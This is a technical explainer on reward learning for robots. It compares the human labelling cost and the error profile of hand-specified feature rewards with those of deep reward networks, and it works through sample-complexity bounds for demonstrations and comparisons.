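# How many human labels reward learning needs: hand-specified features versus features learned by deep networks

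## Two ways to represent a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour or answers. The program produces a *reward function*, a rule that scores states or behaviour by how much the person wants them, and planning software then searches for behaviour with a high score. An engineer would otherwise write this rule by hand. Learning it helps most where people recognise good behaviour easily but struggle to put it into numbers. For example, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off, such as following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They wrote that they could drive competently but were not confident that they could state the weights, meaning how much each of these things should count.

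Before learning starts, a designer has to decide what form the rule may take. The designer can write down a few quantities that probably matter and have the program learn how much each one counts, or train a deep neural network on the unprocessed description of the situation, so that the network has to find the relevant quantities too. This choice affects how many *labels* (single pieces of human input of any kind) the program needs and which mistakes remain after it has learned from all of them.

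### The cup and the laptop

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a seven-jointed robot arm that carries a cup across a table. A person nearby does not want the cup to pass over a laptop on the table. A state, s, describes the arm and the objects at one moment. A movement is a series of states, and its reward is the sum of those states' rewards.

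A person can show a robot what they want in several ways. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, define three for robot arms. In a *demonstration*, the person holds the arm and guides it through the whole task. In a *correction*, the person pushes or twists the arm while it is moving by itself, to fix one part of the movement. In a *comparison*, the person only watches, and picks the better of two movements.

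None of these labels specifies the reward directly. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person dragging the arm away from the laptop. This also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these effects. The form of the program's reward determines which explanations the program can consider.

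### Weights on features, or a network on the raw state

A *feature* is a number computed from the state that may matter to the reward. For the cup task Bobu and colleagues wrote down features like these:

- **Laptop:** max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres from the gripper to the laptop. The value is 0.3 directly above the laptop, falls to zero at 30 cm and stays there.
- **Table:** the height of the gripper above the table.
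- **Cup angle:** zero when the cup is upright, rising as it tips.

A *feature-based reward* usually takes a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values, which the designer fixes, and w is the list of weights, which the program learns. So there are three unknowns, but effectively only two for choosing behaviour, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking of movements.

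Coarser weights further reduce the number of possible rewards. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arm with a coffee mug and simulates people whose preferences depend on five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, a human and the human's face, and the tilt of the mug. Each weight can be +1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where all five weights are 0, there are 242 possible rewards, and a program given the five features would only need to find the right one.

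A *reward network* drops the list of features:

r(s) = f(s)

Here f is a deep neural network and s is the *raw state*. In the cup task, the raw state was 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, and the rotation of the gripper. Bobu and colleagues used a network of two layers with 128 units each. If the layers are fully connected and have bias terms, the first has 3,584 adjustable numbers, the second has 16,512 and the output layer has 129, which makes 20,225 in total.

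That figure overstates the gap. Twenty thousand parameters do not require twenty thousand labels, because one label constrains thousands of parameters at once and many parameter settings give the same reward. A more important difficulty is that none of the 27 inputs is the distance to the laptop. From labels about whole movements, the network has to learn both how to compute that distance from coordinates, including the cut-off at 30 cm, and how much weight to give it relative to the height of the cup. Bobu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to using demonstrations, which are meant to teach the reward, to teach the underlying features as well, which they do poorly.

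### Turning a label into evidence

To fit either w or f, the program needs a model of how a person's answers depend on the reward. For comparisons the usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing the strength as the exponential of a score lets the score be any number, positive or negative. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to pairs of short video clips, with the summed reward R of a clip as its score:

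P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players predicting who wins, regardless of how high their ratings are.

Suppose the true weights are −1 on the laptop feature and −0.5 on height, with no weight on the cup's angle, and each clip lasts ten time steps. In clip A the arm goes round the laptop at a height of 0.2 m, so the laptop feature stays at zero and the summed reward is 10 × (−0.5 × 0.2) = −1.0. In clip B the arm stays 10 cm from the laptop's centre at a height of 0.1 m, so the laptop feature is 0.2 and the summed reward is 10 × (−0.2 − 0.05) = −2.5. The difference is 1.5, so the person should pick clip A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Doubling both weights would raise that to 0.95, so in this model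 the overall size of the weights reflects how consistent the person's answers are.

Other answer models give slightly different figures. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.82 to 0.79 and caps the probability of any answer at 95%. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used normally distributed noise (a probit model), which gives about 0.86 for the same pair when σ = 1. The models differ more when one option is obviously better. Plain Bradley-Terry gives a careless click on such a pair almost zero probability, so a single one can shift the fit a good deal.

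A demonstration needs one more step, because the person never says what the alternatives were. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice from all the movements the person could have shown. The probability of a demonstration is then exp(βR) for the chosen movement divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all the possible movements, where β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward movements. Bayes' rule turns that probability into a belief about the reward. Suppose β = 1 and there are two hypotheses, the weights above and a rival in which the laptop's weight is zero. A single comparison in which the person prefers A to B favours the first hypothesis by about 2 to 1. If the person instead demonstrates route A when nine routes like B were also available, the odds rise to about 5 to 1. The extra evidence depends on an assumption about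 what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the program never observes these alternatives and may get them wrong. On a real arm there are also infinitely many alternatives, so programs estimate the sum from a sample of movements.

Corrections fit the same scheme, where the alternatives are the other pushes the person might have given. The formulas in all three cases contain only R, so the same label can train either a weighted sum or a network. This makes it possible to compare how many labels each needs.

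### Two kinds of error

Statisticians split the error of a learned model into two parts. Let L(r) measure how badly a reward r predicts the person's choices. Then, in the decomposition that Bousquet, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, presents,

L(learned) − L(true) = [L(best available) − L(true)] + [L(learned) − L(best available)]

where "best available" means the best reward that the chosen form can express. The first bracket is the *representation error* (the statistical literature says approximation error). It remains when no reward the model can express matches what the person wants. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from having too few labels and shrinks as labels are added. Only the second depends on the data. A more flexible form tends to lower the first and, for a fixed number of labels, raise the second, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale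 Learning*, call the usual tradeoff for small-scale learning problems.

Hwang and colleagues give a clear example of estimation error. A person demonstrates one movement of the mug, and the path is consistent with wanting to stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or follow a curve. A reward network can represent the correct reward, but one demonstration isn't enough to identify it. With few demonstrations, the network may instead learn to rely on an irrelevant detail of the state (a *confounded feature*, if the detail correlates with the reward in the training data without causing it). More demonstrations, with the laptop and the human in new places, would rule out the wrong explanations.

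*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of representation error. A person keeps pushing the robot's arm down because they want cups close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. No weights on the existing features can express this preference, and further pushes don't help because an ordinary learner uses each one as evidence about the features it has.

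The damage from leaving out a feature depends on how much that feature affects the reward. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as w · φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is whatever the features miss. They show that their method, which learns from demonstrations, then does worse than the demonstrator by at most a constant times the largest value of ε. This guarantee is useful if the missing feature is a minor taste, but very weak if it is something as important as the laptop.

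Feature-based rewards tend to suffer from representation error and networks from estimation error, but networks also have representation error whenever their input leaves something out. Ngui and colleagues tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only while the robot carries an open cup. One network they tested, taken from earlier work, received the arm's state and the positions of objects but not whether the cup was open. It therefore learned the same feature for open and closed cups, and no number of labels could have changed that. Two graph networks that did receive the cup's attributes came close to zero error on the closed cup.

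### From chosen features to pixels

The two forms in the cup example can be combined, because a designer chooses separately which numbers go into the reward and how flexible the function of those numbers is. Bıyık and colleagues used a short list of chosen features with a very flexible function for a robot that played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A weighted sum would need several features to express which targets a person likes, for instance the distance to each one. With a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit curved and bumpy functions, the speed and angle of the shot were enough. But a flexible function cannot restore information that its inputs lack. Bobu and colleagues note that a fixed set of features limits what a program can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them.

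A reward model can also combine hand-specified features with a network. Mehta and Losey point out that a network can take both the raw state and any known features as input, which makes the weighted sum a special case of the network. For one model, Ngui and colleagues wrote relations between the gripper and each object by hand, such as the distance to the object's edge, and fed them to a small network.

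| Input to the reward | Numbers per input | Function on top | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and angle of a shot | 2 | Gaussian process | Bıyık and colleagues |
| Relations between gripper and objects | a short list per object | small shared network | Ngui and colleagues |
| Positions and gripper rotation, mug task | 19 | network, also given an instruction in words | Hwang and colleagues |
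| Joint and object positions, gripper rotation, cup task | 27 | network | Bobu and colleagues |
| Four stacked frames of an Atari game | 28,224 | image network | Christiano and colleagues |

The last three rows all count as raw state, but the size increases about a thousandfold from 27 numbers to 28,224. In the cup task, the state already includes the laptop's coordinates because the researchers assumed that the robot knows where the objects are. A network that works from pixels first has to find the laptop in the image.

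Compact simulator states, though called "raw" inputs, can resemble a list of hand-specified features. Christiano and colleagues also trained networks on simulated robots, using the simulator's own readings as input instead of images. They note in a footnote that the true rewards in those tasks were second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so a simpler learner would have been enough for those tasks alone. The number of labels used in such an experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how many are needed to learn from camera images.

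In the cup task, Bobu and colleagues had trouble training networks to learn single features even from 27 numbers. They found it surprisingly hard to use positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in misleading ways. They reported results for networks that received only one or the other, which means a person had already narrowed the input before training.

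## Deciding what to count as cost

Researchers usually report *sample efficiency* as the number of labels a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. These counts are hard to compare. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start a feature-based learner with 10 demonstrations, while Christiano and colleagues trained networks on 700 comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. A demonstration takes longer than a quick comparison, and Merker and colleagues generated their 10 demonstrations with a program. The two groups also measured success differently, and neither count includes the time someone spent writing features. A fairer comparison converts the labels to human time, corrects for simulated teachers, uses the same measure of success throughout and then adds whatever else the label counts omit.

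### Seconds per label

Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of 1 to 2 seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At 4 seconds per answer, 900 comparisons take an hour. Clips shorter than this saved little time in early tests. The network learned more from each longer clip but less from each frame. The researchers estimated that comparing whole movements would take about ten times as much human time per answer.

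That estimate fits a later measurement. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis pairs of videos of a kitchen robot. Participants got through about 41 comparisons in the 30 minutes allowed, or 44 seconds per comparison. The full set of 153 would have taken almost two hours. They filled in a questionnaire about their preferences in just over 4 minutes and gave feedback in their own words in just over 6. People without motor impairments might well compare videos faster, but 4 seconds is clearly too low for anyone who has to watch two whole movements.

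How long a demonstration takes depends heavily on the input device. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable. Guiding the arm by hand took 17 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the task, and using a joystick took 26 to 65. Some demonstrations failed when the robot replayed them. For the cable, only 58% of replays succeeded after hand-guiding and 53% after the joystick, so each success took about 41 seconds of teaching by hand or 123 by joystick. These figures are probably upper limits for reward learning, since a clumsy demonstration can still show what the person wants, but they leave out the time needed to introduce people to the robot and reset the scene.

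Corrections are harder to count because one push can last several time steps. In a simulated laptop task in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, all within one movement. In the later user study, each movement lasted 15 seconds, and the person had to watch all of it to know when to push. It therefore makes sense to count the whole movement, however many pushes it contains.

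| Label | Seconds of a person's time | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of 1–2 second clips | 3–5 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Comparison of robot videos | about 44 | Shankar and colleagues |
| Demonstration, guiding the arm by hand | 17–24 | Vanc and colleagues |
| Demonstration, joystick | 26–65 | Vanc and colleagues |
| Demonstration, hand gestures | 38–75 | Vanc and colleagues |
| All corrections to one movement | 15 | *Physical Interaction as Communication* |

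Waiting time can matter as much as answering time. Users in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) waited about 45 seconds for the program to choose each comparison, and several complained about the wait. A program that chooses its questions carefully may need fewer answers but take longer overall.

### Simulated and real teachers

Many published counts come from a *simulated teacher*, a program that uses a known reward to answer queries in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues tested both human and simulated teachers. On the simulated robots, people's labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, people's labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often matched the results of a simulated teacher that gave 40% fewer labels.

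People did better than the program in two cases. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which the game's own score did not. In both cases, people were in effect judging by a more helpful reward than the program's. The robot results come from a single run with human answers per task, so "half to equally efficient" is a rough range.

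Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test what happens when the teacher is imperfect. Their basic simulated teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. They then changed one thing at a time:

- **Stochastic:** the answers are random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
- **Mistake:** the program reverses 10% of its answers.
- **Skip:** it gives no answer when neither clip is good enough.
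- **Equal:** it declares a tie when the clips are close.
- **Myopic:** it gives more weight to the end of each clip.

They ran two network learners on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both learners did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training targets less certain, barely helped. Skipping pairs and declaring ties didn't cause the same harm, and on the harder walking task both worked better than answering every pair perfectly. So it seems sensible to let people say they can't tell.

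A short calculation shows why a 10% error rate is expensive. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If one answer in ten is reversed at random, the most it can carry is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

so even an ideal learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers. The usual training method can do worse than that. In a toy problem with five comparisons, one of them wrong, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how hard each comparison pulled on the learned weight. The wrong one kept pulling with a strength of about 1.5 throughout training, against 0.3 to 0.4 for each correct one.

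Researchers can reduce such errors by asking several people about each pair, but each label then requires several answers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run with 1,000 labels per task. Each label was the majority vote of 50 people, and the researchers collected votes on twice as many pairs as they used, for a total of 100,000 answers per task.

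Even so, the crowd fell behind the simulated teacher in the last round of labels, after the two had performed almost identically. The final walking policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) trained on the crowd's labels earned 80% of the return obtained with the true reward, against 91% for the simulated teacher. For standing, the figures were 61% and 96%. People had done better than the program in the first round, when the movements looked mostly random. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people become less able to guide the policy once its behaviour is close to the target. A simulated count is therefore most likely to mislead where the last few per cent of performance matter, but doubling it is reasonable for a first estimate.

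### Three measures of success

A label count also depends on the performance the learner had to reach, which researchers measure in three ways. They can compare the learned reward with the true one, test how well it predicts a person's answers to new comparisons, or use it in a planner or reinforcement learning and score the resulting behaviour. The score is often reported as *regret*, the true reward of the best behaviour minus that of the behaviour the robot chose.

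The cup task shows how these can disagree. Suppose again that the true weights are −1 on the laptop feature and −0.5 on height. Learner A learns weights of −1 and −0.9, and learner B learns −1 and −0.1. A common measure of reward error is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect. The cosine is 0.96 for A and 0.93 for B, so A looks better.

Each learner now chooses between two ten-step routes. The low route passes 18 cm from the laptop's centre at a height of 0.1 m and has a true reward of −0.17 per step. The other goes round the laptop at a height of 0.3 m and has a true reward of −0.15 per step. Learner A scores them −0.21 and −0.27 and picks the low route, for a regret of 0.2 over the ten steps. Learner B scores them −0.13 and −0.03 and picks the better route, so B does better on this task.

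If the only way round the laptop is at a height of 1 m, the true reward of that route falls to −0.5 per step and the low route is best. A now correctly picks the low route. B scores the detour at −0.10 and takes it, for a regret of 3.3. Each learner ranks one of the two pairs of routes correctly, so they have the same accuracy on comparisons, but the regret from B's mistake is more than sixteen times the regret from A's.

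A poor policy doesn't always mean a poor reward. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The researchers scored each reward's agreement with an expert's comparisons on a scale from −1 to 1, then trained policies on it. One participant's reward scored 0.73, but its policies reached the pad in only 17% of attempts. Another scored 0.62, and its policies always reached it. The first reward gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This probably explains the result, because a learning program gets no guidance from such a reward until it happens to land.

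A learned reward can pass its test and still be wrong in places the test never covered. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons, with every relevant feature visible to the learner. The rewards predicted unseen comparisons accurately, yet the policies trained on them did very badly under the true reward. The learned rewards ranked these policies above policies trained on the true reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, attribute such failures mainly to distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the policy to behaviour that was rare in the training data. They prove that a low enough test error limits the worst-case regret, but an error that looks low may not be low enough.

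Policy performance is the best main measure for choosing between hand-specified features and a network. A network has no feature weights to compare with the true ones, and accuracy on comparisons can hide serious mistakes. Both learners should use the same planner or learning algorithm on the same tasks. Testing accuracy on pairs that include behaviour from the trained policy also helps.

### Costs outside the label count

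The largest omitted cost of a feature-based reward is usually the designer's time. There is good evidence that designing rewards by hand is hard, even for experts. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour on a small grid game. The player has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when not thirsty. Participants had to choose just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

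Fifty-three percent of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One expert gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and under that reward the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most of the experts had rated how good each state was and overlooked how rewards add up over time. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of them had already tried another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

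Other studies tested ways to help people design rewards. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners adjusted their eight weights 44 times on average when they could see the agreement score, and their policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. When they couldn't see it, they made 50 adjustments on average and their policies landed in 20% of attempts. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), sessions took about 90 minutes even though participants only chose between finished rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports that people worked faster, and with lower regret, when they designed a separate reward for each environment and a program combined them.

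These studies are only indirect evidence about feature-based learning, where labels set the weights and the designer writes only the features. None of them measured how long it takes to write a feature list, so a team has to log its own hours. Networks also need a designer. Lee and colleagues, for example, tuned their learners' settings separately for each environment. Extra tuning runs take no human time when the teacher is simulated, but with real people, every run that needs answers to new questions would.

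The budget should also include environment interaction. Metcalf and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot taking 20 steps per second would need about seven hours, plus resets and someone to supervise it. If a learner starts from a pretrained model, any human labels collected for that pretraining count as well, unless the model already exists and is free to use.

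### A worksheet

The total human time is roughly

T = D + n × s × p × (t + w) / u

where D is the designer's time, n the number of labels used, s the correction for a simulated teacher (1 for real people, 2 as a cautious default), p the number of people per label, t the seconds each person spends on a label, w the seconds they wait, and u the share of collected labels that are usable. If there are several kinds of label, the second term is worked out for each kind and added up.

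The table applies this to a coffee-carrying task with eight candidate features and to the walking task.

| | Feature-based reward | Reward network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Merker and colleagues | Metcalf and colleagues |
| Labels | 10 demonstrations, then 10 comparisons (assumed) | 1,000 comparisons |
| Seconds per label | 20 per demonstration; 44 plus 45 waiting per comparison | 4 (assumed) |
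| Teacher | simulated, so × 2 | real people |
| People per label | 1 | 1 (50 in the study) |
| Labelling time | 36 minutes | 67 minutes (111 hours in the study) |
| Writing features | 4 hours (assumed, 30 minutes each) | none |
| Environment | 50,000 computer-generated movements | 500,000 steps |
| Pretraining | a language model that flags irrelevant features | 9,000 steps of exploration without labels |
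| Measure of success | match between learned and true reward | policy return, 71% of that with the true reward, averaged over training |

The tasks and measures differ, so the table cannot show which learner is better, but it does show which entries matter most. Suppose both columns described the same task and each new user wanted something different. The features would be written once, while the labelling would be repeated for every user, so the feature-based reward would take less human time in total after about eight users. If each of the network's comparisons took 44 seconds instead of 4, its labelling would take 12 hours per user, and the feature-based reward would take less time even for the first user. The network's 67 minutes is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that one person's answer is as good as the majority vote of 50. In the first round of the walker study, people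 agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

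## Estimating the labels needed from the number of features

Theorists have derived formulas for how many demonstrations or comparisons are enough to fit weights to a given list of features. The formulas greatly overestimate the number needed, but they show how it changes when a designer adds features, requires more precision or does without a list.

### A bound for demonstrations

The best-known formula comes from Abbeel and Ng. They multiply a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, behaviour that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

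For each feature i, let μᵢ be its expected discounted total when the demonstrator acts. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of these totals, w · μ. Two behaviours with the same μ therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. A robot arm that matches a person's totals for the laptop, height and cup angle does as well as the person, even if the program never identifies which of the three the person cared about.

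Abbeel and Ng's program searches for matching behaviour in rounds. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every behaviour found so far by the widest margin, plans the best behaviour for those weights and adds it to the collection. When no weights give the demonstrator a margin above the allowed error, some mixture of the collected behaviours matches the demonstrator closely enough. More rounds take more computing time but no more demonstrations, because the program uses demonstrations only to estimate the demonstrator's totals, by averaging over m examples.

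Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Let ε be the largest acceptable shortfall in total reward and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The number of demonstrations then follows in four steps:

1. Take one feature and multiply its total by (1 − γ), so that it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent numbers in that range can stray from its expected value. The probability of an error above τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m).
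2. With k features, the probability that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, 2k exp(−2τ²m). This is the *union bound*.
3. Half of ε goes to errors in the estimated totals and half to imperfect matching. Abbeel and Ng measure the error in the totals as a straight-line distance in k dimensions, where k errors of equal size e make a distance of e√k. Each total must therefore be right to within ε/(2√k), which means τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k).
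4. Setting the probability from step 2 equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Suppose ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, which allows a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum total, and δ = 0.05. With 15 features, each scaled average must be accurate to within 0.013, and the formula gives about 19,200 demonstrations. Guiding a robot arm through them at 20 seconds each would take about 107 hours.

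### A bound that grows more slowly

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses behaviour and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst. Their formula is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is a third of ε if there are no other sources of error. The factor k has gone. In their setting the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the error in the reward is a weighted average of the errors in the features and can't exceed the largest of them. A longer list doesn't require each total to be more precise. It only gives more chances for one of them to be wrong.

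| Features | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6,600 | 9,900 |
| 15 | 19,200 | 11,500 |
| 64 | 100,500 | 14,100 |

Below nine features, Abbeel and Ng's older bound is smaller. Above that, Syed and Schapire's is smaller, and the gap widens quickly because each doubling of the number of features adds only about 1,250 demonstrations to their figure. Syed and Schapire believe the same saving applies to Abbeel and Ng's method. If so, the factor k comes from Abbeel and Ng's proof rather than their method, and long feature lists need fewer demonstrations than their formula suggests.

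Because the weights must be positive, the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who is unsure can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, which adds about 1,300 to the number of demonstrations needed for either 15 or 64 features. But knowing the signs can help more than the demonstrations do. Syed and Schapire built a driving simulator with three features (speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road) and gave their program a demonstrator who drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The program learned to drive at medium speed without hitting anything, and it did the same when given no demonstrations.

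### One drive instead of 19,200

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used 15 features and one two-minute demonstration of each driving style. Five features recorded where the car was (in one of three lanes or off the road on either side), and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles, ranging from careful driving to ramming other cars, and the program learned a recognisable imitation of each.

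The experiment had a looser standard than the theorem. It had no true reward to score the results against, and the researchers picked each final policy by inspection. They list six of the features, and for four of the styles the learned policy's averages on these were within 0.05 of the demonstrator's. In the ramming style, the learned policy spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, while the demonstrator spent 47%. This difference would exceed the allowance of 0.1 if the reward depended only on the middle lane. But a somewhat looser standard can't account for a factor of 19,200.

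Most of the gap comes from two worst-case assumptions. One is the factor k. If Syed and Schapire are right that it is avoidable, each average only has to be right to within 0.05 (half the allowance), and Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,280 demonstrations for 15 features. The other is that Hoeffding's inequality has to cover features that jump between 0 and 1 from one demonstration to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5. People who repeat a task are usually more consistent than that. If the standard deviation is σ and the averages are roughly normally distributed, the requirement becomes

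m ≈ 2(σ/τ)² · ln(2k/δ)

With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.05, this is 13 demonstrations.

To plan with this version, a designer can record a handful of demonstrations, measure how much each feature's scaled total varies between them, and put the largest σ into the formula. This fails for rare events. If a collision happens in one demonstration in a hundred, there is an 88% chance that 13 demonstrations contain none, which would make the measured σ for collisions zero.

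Even 13 may be too many, for two more reasons. The theorem counts a whole drive as one observation, but the car in Abbeel and Ng's simulator was faster than all the others, so it kept meeting new traffic. The theorem also doesn't assume that the demonstrator is skilled, since it only guarantees that the learner will match them. A learner that treats each demonstration as a deliberate choice among alternatives can learn more from it, if the demonstrator chooses well.

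### What the formulas still tell a designer

In both formulas, halving ε quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, while cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 1% with 15 features adds only 25%. The effect of adding features depends on which formula is closer to the truth. Going from 15 to 64 features multiplies the number of demonstrations by 5.2 in Abbeel and Ng's formula and by 1.2 in Syed and Schapire's.

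Abbeel and Ng tested the effect of the number of features on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. About one region in ten had a reward, so typically six or seven features mattered. An agent moved up, down, left or right, and 30% of its moves went in a random direction. They ran their program once with all 64 features and once with only those that carried a reward, without revealing the size of the rewards. The program needed fewer demonstrations when it was given only the features that carried a reward.

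The program also did well with the full list, approaching the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations. Cutting 64 features to six should reduce the requirement by a factor of 15 under one formula and 1.4 under the other. The grid also makes a long list of features easier to handle, because the agent is always in exactly one region, so the 64 scaled averages add up to 1 and can't all be badly wrong at once. The expected squared distance between the estimated and true averages is therefore at most 1/m, whereas it could reach 16/m with 64 unrelated features.

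When the labels are demonstrations and a designer isn't sure whether a feature matters, it usually makes sense to include it. The designer will need some extra demonstrations if the feature turns out to be unnecessary, but leaving out a feature that matters causes representation error.

### Error that more demonstrations leave in place

The same grid experiment included a learner with this problem. Throughout each region, it used the demonstrator's most frequent action there, without inferring a reward. With few demonstrations, it did better than a program that copied the demonstrator cell by cell, because it had much less to learn. But it never matched the demonstrator's performance, even with many more demonstrations, because good routes require different actions in different parts of a region.

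Syed and Schapire's theorem shows how such an error enters the count. Let ε_R be the representation error per step, meaning the largest gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. Leaving out errors in planning and measurement,

ε′ = (ε − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) / 3

The reward error at each step can accumulate over the whole discounted total, once for the demonstrator and once for the learner, so it is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.99. The allowance in the worked example is ε = 10, so an error of 0.05 per step uses all of it, and no value of m satisfies the theorem. Smaller errors increase the number of demonstrations required. With 15 features, that number rises from 11,500 with no representation error to 18,000 at 0.01, 46,100 at 0.025 and 288,000 at 0.04.

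This too is a worst case. A missing laptop feature matters only while the cup is near the laptop, which may be a few steps in a hundred. If the learner happens to pass the laptop as rarely as the demonstrator does, the errors cancel.

Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action could express any reward, which would remove representation error. By Syed and Schapire's formula, using one feature for each of the grid's 16,384 cells would take 24,100 demonstrations, only about twice the figure for 15 features. However, the guarantee holds only for the environment where the demonstrations took place. A weight on one cell is useless once somebody moves the laptop, while a weight on distance to the laptop still applies. Much of a good feature's value is that it carries over to new situations, and neither theorem measures this.

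Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also do without designer-chosen features. For n states and a actions, their method needs a number of samples proportional to b² ln(na), where b is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The program uses these samples, which aren't human labels, to estimate how the environment responds to actions, and it is given the demonstrator's whole policy in advance. The number of samples needed grows without limit as the demonstrator's actions become harder to distinguish from the next best ones.

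### Comparisons

A demonstration shows the totals of all the features at once, whereas a comparison provides at most one bit of information. The mug task of Hwang and colleagues has 242 possible rewards, and log₂ 242 ≈ 7.9, so identifying the right one takes at least eight comparisons, even with perfect questions and answers. If people reverse one answer in ten, the minimum rises to 15.

For weights that can take any value, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the usual method, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. With d features and n comparisons, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

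error ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward difference between the two options, measured over the pairs in the data. The same rate holds for comparisons of whole movements, where each feature is summed over the movement.

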